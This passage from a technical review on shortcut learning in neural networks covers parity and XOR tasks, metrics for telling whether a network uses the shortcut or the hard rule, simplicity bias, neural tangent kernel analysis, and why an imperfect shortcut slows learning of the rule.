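Perfect accuracy on a fixed training set, as in Merrill and colleagues' experiment, does not prove that a network has learned the parity. The network can instead use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Chou and Hoang's task has about 1,640 of these at r = 0.9.

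Training on fresh data makes memorisation useless if there are enough possible inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar's 100-bit strings will practically never repeat. Qiu and colleagues use 20-bit strings when they compare parity shortcuts of different lengths, so there are only about a million possible strings. They draw 10,000 examples per epoch, and after about 105 epochs they have drawn as many examples as there are strings. Some strings will have come up several times, but a network with 100 hidden units could hardly memorise a million of them. If such a network fails, the likely cause is slow or unsuccessful training rather than a shortage of data.

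With a small fixed training set, both causes are possible. *SynIB* (2026) describes an XOR task with only 300 training examples, a number chosen to give the shortcut a real chance to dominate. The input has two parts, each encoding one bit of the XOR, and one part also contains a shortcut made of continuous numbers. The experimenters strengthen the shortcut by shifting these numbers further in a direction that depends on the label. A larger shift makes the shortcut right more often but probably also easier to detect, so this design does not separate predictivity from availability.

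Without noise, the hard rule can reach 100% accuracy, and any shortfall is due to the network or its training. With noise, the effect depends on where the errors occur. Paren's recipe corrupts a chosen share of blocks, whatever their length. Peters and colleagues compute the label from a clean string and then flip each input bit independently with probability p. This reduces the accuracy of longer parities more, so length and predictivity are no longer independent. At p = 0.1, the parity of the noisy bits still matches the label 82% of the time for two relevant bits, but only 70% for four and 55% for ten.

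Bit flips can also create a shortcut that nobody added. Suppose the label is 1 only if two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. Applying the true rule to the noisy bits gives the right label 74.5% of the time, while always answering 0 is right 75% of the time, so the simpler function fits the training data better than the rule that produced the labels. Peters and colleagues show that this reversal is common for random functions but cannot happen with parity, which remains the best predictor on noisy bits. They therefore construct a different function as a "trap", chosen so that a much simpler function does about as well as it does on the noisy data.

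The shortcut can have its own bits or share bits with the full rule. When it has its own, an experimenter can change them without changing the correct label. If the network's answer changes, the network must depend on the shortcut. In Chou and Hoang's task, the bits are shared, so changing the first number from odd to even also changes the correct label, and a network that has learned the full rule should change its answer too. To keep the label the same, the experimenter also has to change another number.

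Sharing bits between the two rules could also affect learning, since Daniely and Malach's networks learned the full parity with the help of relevant bits that were each predictive on their own. None of the four studies tests this by building the same task with shared bits and with separate ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be as neatly separated as theirs.

Counting bits fixes in advance which rule is easier. If "easy" meant "learned first", the claim that networks learn easy features first would be trivially true. In Paren's design, an 8-bit block has 70 possible sets of four relevant bits, and a 16-bit block has 12,870 possible sets of eight. Difficulty doesn't rise perfectly regularly with bit count, though. Both of Paren's architectures seemed to learn even block lengths more easily than odd ones, so most of the experiments use even lengths.

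Degree is similarly limited, since it is a good guide to difficulty only among functions of the same kind. Qiu and colleagues point out that learning time grows exponentially with degree for parities but only polynomially for staircase functions. Chou and Hoang have no numerical scale of difficulty. Reading one number is plausibly easier than combining five, but their design does not specify how much easier, or whether the first number is easier to use than the largest.

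## How can one tell which rule a trained network uses?

The most direct test is to measure accuracy on conflicting examples alone. A network that copies the shortcut scores 0% on them, which is worse than guessing. The table below gives the expected scores of four networks after training at r = 0.9. In balanced data, all strings are equally likely, so half of them are conflicting.

| What the network does | Training distribution | Balanced data | Agreeing examples | Conflicting examples |
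|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the shortcut | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Computes the parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Computes the parity for 60% of inputs and copies the shortcut for the rest | 96% | 80% | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy on the training distribution is r times the accuracy on agreeing examples plus (1 − r) times the accuracy on conflicting ones. At r = 0.9, conflicting examples count for a tenth of the score, so the mixed network in the last row reaches 96% even though it gets two out of five of them wrong. Accuracy on balanced data is more informative, but it can't distinguish a network that copies the shortcut from one that guesses, because both score 50%.

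It is best to report accuracy on both agreeing and conflicting examples. A network that always gave the opposite of the shortcut's answer would score 100% on conflicting examples without using the hard rule, but 0% on agreeing ones. Chou and Hoang report both accuracies for one-layer transformers trained at r = 0.7 or 0.9. Depending on the configuration, these averaged 90% to 100% on agreeing examples and 1% to 20% on conflicting ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove in their main theorem that as the strings get longer and conflicting examples rarer, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones.

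When the inputs are noisy, even the hard rule gets some training examples wrong, so a high score is harder to interpret. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, with random bit flips in the inputs. On fresh noisy data, the networks came close to the best possible accuracy, with little overfitting. But on clean inputs, most failed to reproduce the function that generated the labels. Clean test data are therefore needed to tell whether a network has learned the rule or only a good predictor for noisy inputs.

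### Correlation and worst-group accuracy

Qiu and colleagues measure how strongly a network's answers correlate with each rule on balanced data. This correlation is the share of strings on which the answers match the rule minus the share on which they differ. Since these shares add up to 1,

accuracy = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of 0 with the hard rule therefore means 50% accuracy, and a correlation of 0.95 means 97.5%.

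The two correlations contain the same information as the two group accuracies. Let A be the accuracy on agreeing examples and C the accuracy on conflicting ones. A correct answer to an agreeing example matches both rules, while a correct answer to a conflicting example matches only the hard rule. On balanced data, this gives

correlation with the hard rule = A + C − 1

correlation with the shortcut = A − C

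The mixed network in the table has correlations of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that guesses has a correlation of 0 with both rules, so the two correlations together distinguish guessing from copying the shortcut, which balanced accuracy cannot do.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group of examples. Each group usually combines one label with one value of the shortcut, such as land birds on water backgrounds in Waterbirds. In the parity tasks, the worst groups are normally the conflicting ones. If A is 1, the correlation with the hard rule equals C, which is why Qiu and colleagues find that this correlation closely matches worst-group accuracy. The correlation equals the mean group accuracy only after rescaling, although they say it is "exactly" the mean group accuracy. For example, a network that copies the shortcut has a mean group accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.

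### Could the network have learned the rule?

Accuracy of 0% on conflicting examples shows that the network follows the shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut kept the network from learning the rule. The rule may have been too hard for that network to learn with that amount of training.

One can control for the shortcut by training the same network with a useless shortcut (r = 0.5) or none. Qiu and colleagues compare the number of epochs needed to learn the rule with the number needed at r = 0.5. LaBonte and Muthukumar run their simulation on XOR with and without the shortcut. In Chou and Hoang's task with the largest number as the shortcut, one-layer, one-head transformers reached 100% accuracy on conflicting examples in 10 of 30 runs at r = 0.5, but in none of 30 at r = 0.9. The architecture can therefore compute the parity of the sum, and the strong shortcut is probably why it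 failed to at r = 0.9.

A failed control is harder to interpret, because a network that can learn a rule may still fail to learn it under the conditions tested. Two-layer, two-head transformers did not learn the same rule in any of 30 runs at r = 0.5, but they learned it in all ten runs when the integers went only up to 10, and in most runs on the original task at r = 0.9.

Comparing training and test accuracy helps to explain such failures. Paren trained transformers on a single noiseless parity of 9 bits out of 18, with no shortcut:

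| Training examples | Training steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% | The network fitted the examples but not the rule |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | The network had not yet learned anything useful |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | The network learned the rule |

The first two networks have nearly the same test accuracy, but the first needed more data and the second needed more training. Without the training accuracy, both would seem unable to learn an 18-bit feature.

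When the data contain a shortcut, it helps to compare accuracy on training and new examples separately for conflicting examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a network gets the conflicting training examples right but new ones wrong, it has probably memorised the exceptions. If it gets both wrong, it has not fitted the exceptions even in the training data.

Architecture can also affect how networks fail the same test. In Peters and colleagues' "trap" task, neither transformers nor LSTMs learned the true function. The transformers approached the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data, as a network using the simpler trap function would. The LSTMs did no better on that data than if they had memorised their training data. Clean test accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

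### Longer training and repeated runs

A network that follows the shortcut may still learn the rule later. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the rule perfectly even at r = 0.99. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers, accuracy on conflicting examples began to recover after between a few hundred and more than 10,000 epochs. Someone who stopped training after 5,000 epochs would have concluded that some of these networks would never abandon the shortcut. Chou and Hoang's one-layer networks mostly kept using the shortcut for all 15,000 epochs, but no finite run can prove that they would never have stopped.

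A larger training budget does not always reveal which rule a network uses. For a 22-bit feature, Paren gave a transformer 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, 30 times the standard budget. It reached 77% accuracy on the training set and 70% on the test set, so it had learned something but was far from finished.

Random starting weights also affect the outcome. Qiu and colleagues report large differences between runs when the agreement rate is high and the shortcut is a long parity. With limited training data, the final accuracy depended heavily on the starting weights. They repeated their main comparisons 30 times. Paren used at least five runs per setting, and Peters and colleagues used 300 per model, randomising both the hyperparameters and the starting weights.

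The number of runs matters most when a network never succeeds. Zero successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit falls to about 10% for 30 runs and about 1% for 300.

Averages can also hide differences between runs. Paren's transformers had an average test accuracy of 76% on the 18-bit feature with 8,000 examples. Every run could have learned part of the task, or about half could have learned it perfectly while the rest stayed at chance. The second is at least as plausible, since computing parity from only some of the relevant bits gives chance accuracy. Reporting the share of runs that succeeded avoids this ambiguity, but it requires a definition of success.

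Chou and Hoang check each network every 100 epochs and count a run as successful if it gets all 2,048 conflicting test examples right at any check, even if its accuracy later falls. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks passed this test at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later fell back towards the shortcut and six remained stable. The success rate is therefore 70% if a network only has to reach the rule, but 20% if it also has to keep it. The criterion can also be too strict. One run counts as a failure although it got 2,047 of the 2,048 examples right before falling to 3%.

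Other studies use lower thresholds. Qiu and colleagues record when the correlation with the hard rule reaches 0.95, and Peters and colleagues require 95% accuracy on clean inputs. Either threshold excludes a network that only copies the shortcut, but because the criteria differ, success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Rules that a network encodes but does not use

Tests of a network's answers cannot detect a rule that is present in its hidden layers but has no effect on the output. Qiu and colleagues look for such rules with a probe, which gives what they call the *decoded correlation*:

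1. Pass up to 2,000 balanced examples through the network and record the activity of the last hidden layer.
2. Fit a new output layer to this activity by logistic regression, with either the hard rule or the shortcut as the target.
3. Measure the new layer's correlation with that target on up to 2,000 other balanced examples.

Suppose a network's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the hard rule, but the decoded correlation is 0.9. The hidden layers then contain most of what is needed to compute the rule, but the original output layer uses little of it. Retraining the last layer can also fix this. If both correlations are near zero, the probe provides no evidence of the rule in the last hidden layer.

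A high decoded correlation for a feature does not show that the network uses that feature. In Qiu and colleagues' parity task with a 4-bit shortcut and a 10-bit rule, the shortcut could still be decoded with high agreement long after the network had learned the rule.

Decoding a feature with a probe also does not show that the network learned the feature in training. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network, and shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random weights scramble the input but do not necessarily destroy the information in it. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score with its score on the same network before training, especially when the shortcut is a single input bit.

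### Why the easy feature can dominate a network's activity

Even when a network computes both an easy and a hard feature perfectly, the easy one can account for most of its internal activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show this with a four-layer MLP that receives 32 bits and has two separate outputs. The easy output copies one bit, and the hard output gives the parity of four other bits. The two features are statistically independent, so neither is a shortcut for the other. After training, the network computed both with 100% accuracy on new examples.

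The experimenters then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explains. They predicted the activity from the feature's value by linear regression and calculated

R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − w f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

Here φ(x) is the layer's activity for input x minus its average, f(x) is the feature's value as ±1, and w is the vector that gives the best prediction. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports an R² of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Since R² grows with the square of w, changing the easy feature moves the activity roughly three times as far as changing the hard one. The output layer can make up for this with larger weights, so accuracy does not suffer.

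Part of the gap is due to the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the activity kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When the experimenters trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each version produces different patterns of activity. A regression on the final parity value misses some of these patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all activity related to the four hard-feature bits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

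This imbalance can mislead researchers who simplify a network's activity before examining it, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activity varies most. With the top two components, the easy feature was perfectly readable, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. In a plot of the top two, the network would appear to compute only the easy feature. A probe on the full activity avoids this problem because the hard feature is readable there.

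Similarity scores have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between each pair of inputs in each of two networks' activity, then correlates the two sets of distances. The easy feature produces the largest distances, so it influences the score most. A network that computed both features scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features scored as less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy features. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether two networks follow the same rule.

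The bias is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues also found it in transformers. But in one task, image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. MLPs trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

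Researchers have to change a feature to find out what it contributes to the output. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction associated with one feature. This reversed the network's answers for that feature on every test input without changing its answers for the other feature, except when they made a very large shift along the hard feature's direction. Smaller shifts were enough to reverse the answers for the hard feature, so it mattered to the output despite its small share of the activity.

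Chou and Hoang ran a comparable test on networks that had learned a shortcut. They set the attention layer's output to zero in one-layer, one-head transformers trained at r = 0.9 with the first number as the shortcut. Accuracy on conflicting examples rose by 42 percentage points on average. This indicates that attention contributed to the shortcut, but it does not show that the networks had also learned the parity of the sum. Their accuracy started near 0%, so one would expect a rise of about this size if removing the shortcut reduced them to chance.

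## Which rule does a network adopt when both fit the training data?

When the two rules agree on every training example (r = 1), networks usually adopt the easier rule and often ignore the other completely. They can do the same even when the easier feature is the worse predictor. Most of the evidence comes from images and continuous features rather than parities. Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature easy and why training favours it.

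### Features that predict the label equally well

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two of these features always went together. They then tested how accurately a probe could read each feature from the hidden layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the probe read colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately, and in some layers less accurately than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the probe read shape more accurately than texture. The order was the same in an untrained network, so training strengthened the features that were already easiest to read when the weights were random.

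In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested which features determine a network's output. Their inputs had 50 coordinates, each sufficient to predict the label. In one coordinate, positive examples lay above zero and negative ones below, so a single threshold separated them. In each of the others, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced a coordinate's values with those from randomly chosen examples.

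Scrambling the simple, one-threshold coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the banded coordinates together changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. Networks relied on the simple coordinate even when there were 249 banded ones. They could also learn the banded coordinates, reaching 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. The input has d coordinates, of which one is simple, one is three-band and the rest are noise. The three-band coordinate takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether it is 0. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the three-band one by a factor of roughly √d. Adding the two ±1 bits of an XOR and halving the sum gives a three-band coordinate, so the theorem shows that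 the network gives the simple coordinate more weight even when the XOR's bits have already been added together.

While that proof concerns the start of training, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) deals with the end. It proves that, under some technical conditions, if a very wide network of this kind converges, its output depends only on the coordinate in which a single threshold separates the classes, no matter how many other coordinates could also predict the label. The paper's proof requires the coordinates to be independent of each other given the label. The bits of an XOR violate this requirement, because the label and one bit determine the other.

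Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used pictures of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. All four cues pointed to the same one of three classes in training but to different classes in testing, so each answer revealed which cue the network had followed. The researchers trained three architectures ten times each, and all of them followed colour almost without exception. In a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, accuracy on the other cues was at the chance level of one third. When colour was no longer available as a cue, the networks followed size instead.

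On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age. None of the three fully explained the networks' answers, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

### When the easier feature is the worse predictor

When two features predict the labels equally well, relying on the easier one doesn't reduce accuracy until the data change. In Hermann and Lampinen's 32-bit task, networks relied on the easier feature even when it was less accurate than the XOR feature, which was right 90% of the time. When the easy feature was uninformative, a five-layer MLP relied on the XOR feature, which shows that 256 training examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied more on it than on the XOR feature.

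Shah and colleagues found a similar loss when a simple coordinate was right 95% of the time and seven-band coordinates were always right. Their networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples and fell to chance when the simple coordinate was scrambled. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, presumably because they had memorised most of the cases where the simple coordinate was wrong. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

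In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied predictivity and availability separately to test how much more available a feature must be for a network to prefer it to a more predictive one. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. They placed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction, and multiplied the shortcut number by a constant to make it more available. Because the two numbers were correlated, even the best possible classifier made some use of the shortcut, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

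When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they also relied on it when it was the worse predictor. Networks were clearly biased toward a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were nearly unbiased.

Their theory for very wide two-layer networks predicts that networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, respond more to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is a feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with its predictivity. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so the network favors the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. If its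 predictivity were 0.6, it would need about five times the amplification. The theorem relies on several approximations, and it predicts which feature the network favors but not by how much.

In parity tasks, every bit has the same size, so amplification cannot explain why a single bit is easier to learn than an XOR. The difference comes from how the network has to combine the bits.

### What does "simple" mean?

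Researchers have proposed at least six ways to measure this difference. Here they are for a single bit and for the XOR of two bits:

| Meaning of "simple" | Single bit | XOR of two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability: accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 75% |
| Linear pieces needed in the decision boundary | 1 | 2 |
| Frequency: degree of the function in ±1 notation | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 2 |
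| Description length: operations in a formula with AND, OR and NOT | 0 | 5 |
| Early learning | Usually first | Usually later |

Hermann and Lampinen's results support the first measure, although they applied it to the hidden layers of untrained networks rather than to raw inputs. Shah and colleagues counted linear pieces. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) measures description length both by simplifying a function's logical formula and by compressing the list of its outputs. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues prove that very wide networks learn lower-degree functions more easily when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which connects frequency with early learning.

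The single bit is simpler than the XOR by all six measures, so an experiment with this pair cannot show which measure matters. The rankings differ for other functions. The majority vote of 101 bits needs only one linear piece, so it is simpler than an XOR by that measure, but its sensitivity is about 8, compared with 2 for the XOR. The parity of 20 bits has a very short computer program (add the bits and check whether the sum is odd), but its sensitivity and degree are both 20. Written as an OR of AND terms, it needs 524,288 terms, so even the length of its description depends on the language used.

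Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's description length by finding the smallest network that could fit it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. A ResNet followed the cues in the same order. However, they had to train each network to find out whether it was large enough, so the parameter counts partly measure how easy a cue is to learn.

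### A single bit against an XOR in a very wide network

For one type of network, the outcome at r = 1 can be calculated. When a network is extremely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights, each weight barely moves during training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its *neural tangent kernel* describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel has eigenfunctions, patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. With squared error, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks as

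e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and t the training time. A larger eigenvalue means faster learning.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, prove that on uniformly random bits, every parity is an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits in the parity. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the eigenvalues for parities of one and two bits.

Now suppose the shortcut is x₃, the hard rule is x₁x₂, and the two are equal in every training example. On these data they are the same function, so the network cannot learn one before the other. With unlimited data and an initial output of zero, it follows from Yang and Salman's result that training ends with

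f(x) = (λ₁x₃ + λ₂x₁x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

When the shortcut and the hard rule agree on a string, the two terms in the network's output add up to the label. When they conflict, the terms have opposite signs, and the one with the larger eigenvalue determines the answer. For long strings of n bits, the shortcut's eigenvalue λ₁ shrinks like 1/n and the hard rule's eigenvalue λ₂ shrinks like 1/n². In a two-layer ReLU network with 100 input bits, λ₁ is about 100 times λ₂, so the network copies the shortcut on every conflicting string. Longer training would not change this, because both terms grow in the same proportion from the first step.

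The ranking depends on the network. Yang and Salman's general theorem orders parities with odd and even numbers of bits separately, so it does not compare one-bit parities with two-bit parities. A network without biases whose S-shaped units are symmetric around zero cannot compute an XOR. The calculation also leaves out the ability of ordinary networks to build new features during training, which makes staircase functions easier for them to learn.

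Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain shortcuts that come from unbalanced data. They analyse linear networks on clustered inputs, where most examples are in clusters that share the shortcut. Directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster.

The shortcut also keeps more influence after training. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero. A cluster with a share π of the data then gets a weight of size

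w = π / (s + π)

where s is the average variance within the clusters. For clusters with 47.5% and 2.5% of the data, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024 if s = 1, a ratio of 13. If s = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. The size of a cluster thus matters much more when its examples are spread out. This probably explains why Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks while Hermann and colleagues' theory does not, since the latter assumes very little variation within each class.

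The usual classification loss pushes networks to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. Some researchers had blamed shortcuts on this push, but it is not the only cause. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs only moves a linear network towards the squared-error solution, which still favours the shortcut.

Their evidence from larger networks is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut matched the kernel's main eigenfunctions better than the correct labels did, on both Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the match less surprising. In most of their data sets, the shortcut and the correct label agreed on about 95% of examples, so the network had some evidence against the shortcut. Their theory also does not extend directly to parity, because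 a linear network cannot compute an XOR.

### Are simple functions more common, or does training favour them?

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If far more settings compute the shortcut than the hard rule, even a network chosen at random from those that fit the data would usually compute the shortcut. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), this explanation became known as the *volume hypothesis* in 2022. The rival explanation is that gradient descent itself leads to simple functions, for example because it reaches them first.

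Networks with random weights often compute simple functions. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random ReLU networks with seven input bits, and one function turned up in more than 10% of the draws, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. But when the networks had S-shaped units and large weights, no function turned up twice. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that random deep networks compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in the input, and that not every simple function is likely. The parity of all the bits should be among the unlikely ones, since flipping any bit changes its value.

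Scimeca and colleagues favour the volume explanation. They took networks that followed a particular cue, changed the weights by a random amount and retrained them. Networks that had followed colour still did so after large changes, while those that had followed orientation soon switched to colour. Training therefore leads to colour from a large region of weight space. But they retrained every network by gradient descent, so the preference for colour could be due to either the region or the training method.

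The very wide networks discussed above show why the two explanations are hard to separate. If only the output layer is trained, gradient descent gives the same predictions as averaging over all random networks that fit the data. The result has the same form as before, but the eigenvalues differ slightly, and the single bit is favored over the XOR by a factor of about 160 instead of 100.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared random choice with training in networks of ordinary size. Earlier tests had given conflicting results: random choice did worse than gradient descent with up to 32 training examples but about as well in studies with more data. Pakman and colleagues restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many networks with perfect training accuracy reach each level of test accuracy. Simply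 drawing networks until one fits would have taken far too long. For their basic network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found:

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would score 10%, so networks that fit the data do better than chance even without training. Gradient descent improves accuracy further, by a lot when data are scarce and by less when there are more, though still by 13.5 percentage points at 600 images. Neither fitting the data nor gradient descent is enough on its own to explain how well these networks do.

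Test accuracy on digits is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. As *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out, a bias towards simple functions improves generalisation only if the target is also simple. The same sampling method could answer the question for small parity tasks. One would sample networks that fit a training set of strings on which the two rules agree, then test them on strings where the rules conflict. If the sampled networks followed the shortcut less often than trained networks do, the difference would have to come from gradient descent.

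## Why does an imperfect shortcut delay the hard rule?

When the agreement rate r is below 1, some training examples contradict the shortcut. A small network that sees enough fresh data usually still learns the hard rule, but it takes longer than it would without the shortcut. Once the network can predict most labels from the shortcut, few errors remain, so the gradient for learning the hard rule becomes smaller. The length of the delay depends on how early the network learns the shortcut and how rare the conflicting examples are.

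### How long the delay is

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay in an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units. They trained it with SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001, without weight decay, on batches of 64 fresh examples. In their main parity task, the shortcut has 4 bits, the rule has 10 bits and r = 0.9. The network first learns the shortcut completely, while its correlation with the rule is still near zero. Much later, its answers begin to follow the rule, and its correlation with the shortcut falls.

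One experiment varied the shortcut's length to test how its difficulty affects the delay, measured as the number of epochs until the correlation with the rule reached 0.95. The strings always had 20 bits, so the rule was equally hard to learn in isolation. Shorter shortcuts caused longer delays. Even a shortcut nearly as hard as the rule slowed the network noticeably compared with a control at r = 0.5.

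Learning time hardly changed as r increased to about 0.8, and then it rose sharply. Above 0.9, the network was also slower to finish learning the rule after its first sudden improvement. At r = 0.9, about 1,000 of the 10,000 examples in each epoch were conflicting, and the network eventually learned the rule.

Whether the network eventually learns the rule depends on a steady supply of new data. With fixed training sets of 20,000 examples, many runs ended with a low correlation with the rule. Performance also suffered at high r with 40,000 examples. A shortcut that only delays learning in online training can therefore prevent a network from learning the rule when data are limited.

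### The shortcut's larger initial gradient

The delay begins with the difference in gradients at the start of training. As in Barak and colleagues' analysis, consider a hidden unit whose weights all start at 1, so that it takes a majority vote. Let ξₖ be the correlation between this vote and a parity of k bits. For a shortcut of s bits and a rule of c bits, Qiu and colleagues calculate how far the gradient on each kind of relevant bit differs from the gradient on an irrelevant bit. Apart from the sign, the differences are

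shortcut: (r − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁)

rule: ½(ξ꜀₋₁ − ξ꜀₊₁)

The rule's gap doesn't depend on r, so the shortcut does not weaken the rule's signal at the start. The shortcut's own gap is zero at r = 0.5 and grows in proportion to 2r − 1, its correlation with the label. Because ξₖ shrinks quickly as k increases, a shorter parity has a much larger gap. For a 10-bit rule in strings of 21 bits (a majority vote needs an odd number), the formulas give:

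| Bits in the shortcut | Shortcut's gap divided by the rule's gap at r = 0.9 | r at which the two gaps are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.82 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this crossover may partly explain why learning time starts to rise near r = 0.8. That could be true for an 8-bit shortcut, but a 4-bit shortcut already has the larger gradient at r = 0.53. For short shortcuts, the cause must be something that happens after the network has learned them.

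### How a learned shortcut weakens the rule's gradient

Suppose part of the network has learned the shortcut and the rest still has an output close to zero. Let h be the network's total output and y the label, written as +1 or −1. The network's probability for the label +1 is φ(h), where φ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and its loss on an example is −2 log φ(yh). The derivative of this loss with respect to h has size

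2(1 − φ(yh))

The term in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, so an example has little influence on the weights if the network already predicts the correct label with high probability.

If the network can use only the shortcut's bits, the best it can do is to give the shortcut's answer a probability of r. Solving φ(h) = r gives the output

h = log(r / (1 − r)) × shortcut

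where the shortcut's value is +1 or −1. The multiplier is 2.2 at r = 0.9 and 4.6 at r = 0.99. On an agreeing example, the probability of the wrong label is now 1 − r, and on a conflicting example it is r. Before training, it was one half on every example. For 1,000 examples at r = 0.9, these probabilities add up as follows:

| | Before training | After the network has learned the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
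| 900 agreeing examples | 900 × 0.5 = 450 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 |
| 100 conflicting examples | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Total | 500 | 180 |

The two groups now have equal influence, as they would at r = 0.5, so the gradient no longer favours the shortcut. It points in the same direction as it would without a shortcut, but is only 180/500 = 0.36 times as large.

The general derivation takes two lines. For some weight in the untrained part of the network, let g be the label times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Write Eₐ for the average over agreeing strings, E꜀ for the average over conflicting strings and E for the average over all strings. If either the rule or the shortcut is balanced, Eₐ[g] + E꜀[g] = 2E[g]. The size of the gradient is then

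2 · r(1 − r) · Eₐ[g] + 2 · (1 − r)r · E꜀[g] = 4r(1 − r) · E[g]

Without a shortcut, every example has a wrong-label probability of one half, and the gradient is 2 · ½ · E[g] = E[g]. Learning the shortcut has therefore multiplied the rule's gradient by 4r(1 − r):

| r | 4r(1 − r) | Slowdown, 1 / (4r(1 − r)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
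| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25 |

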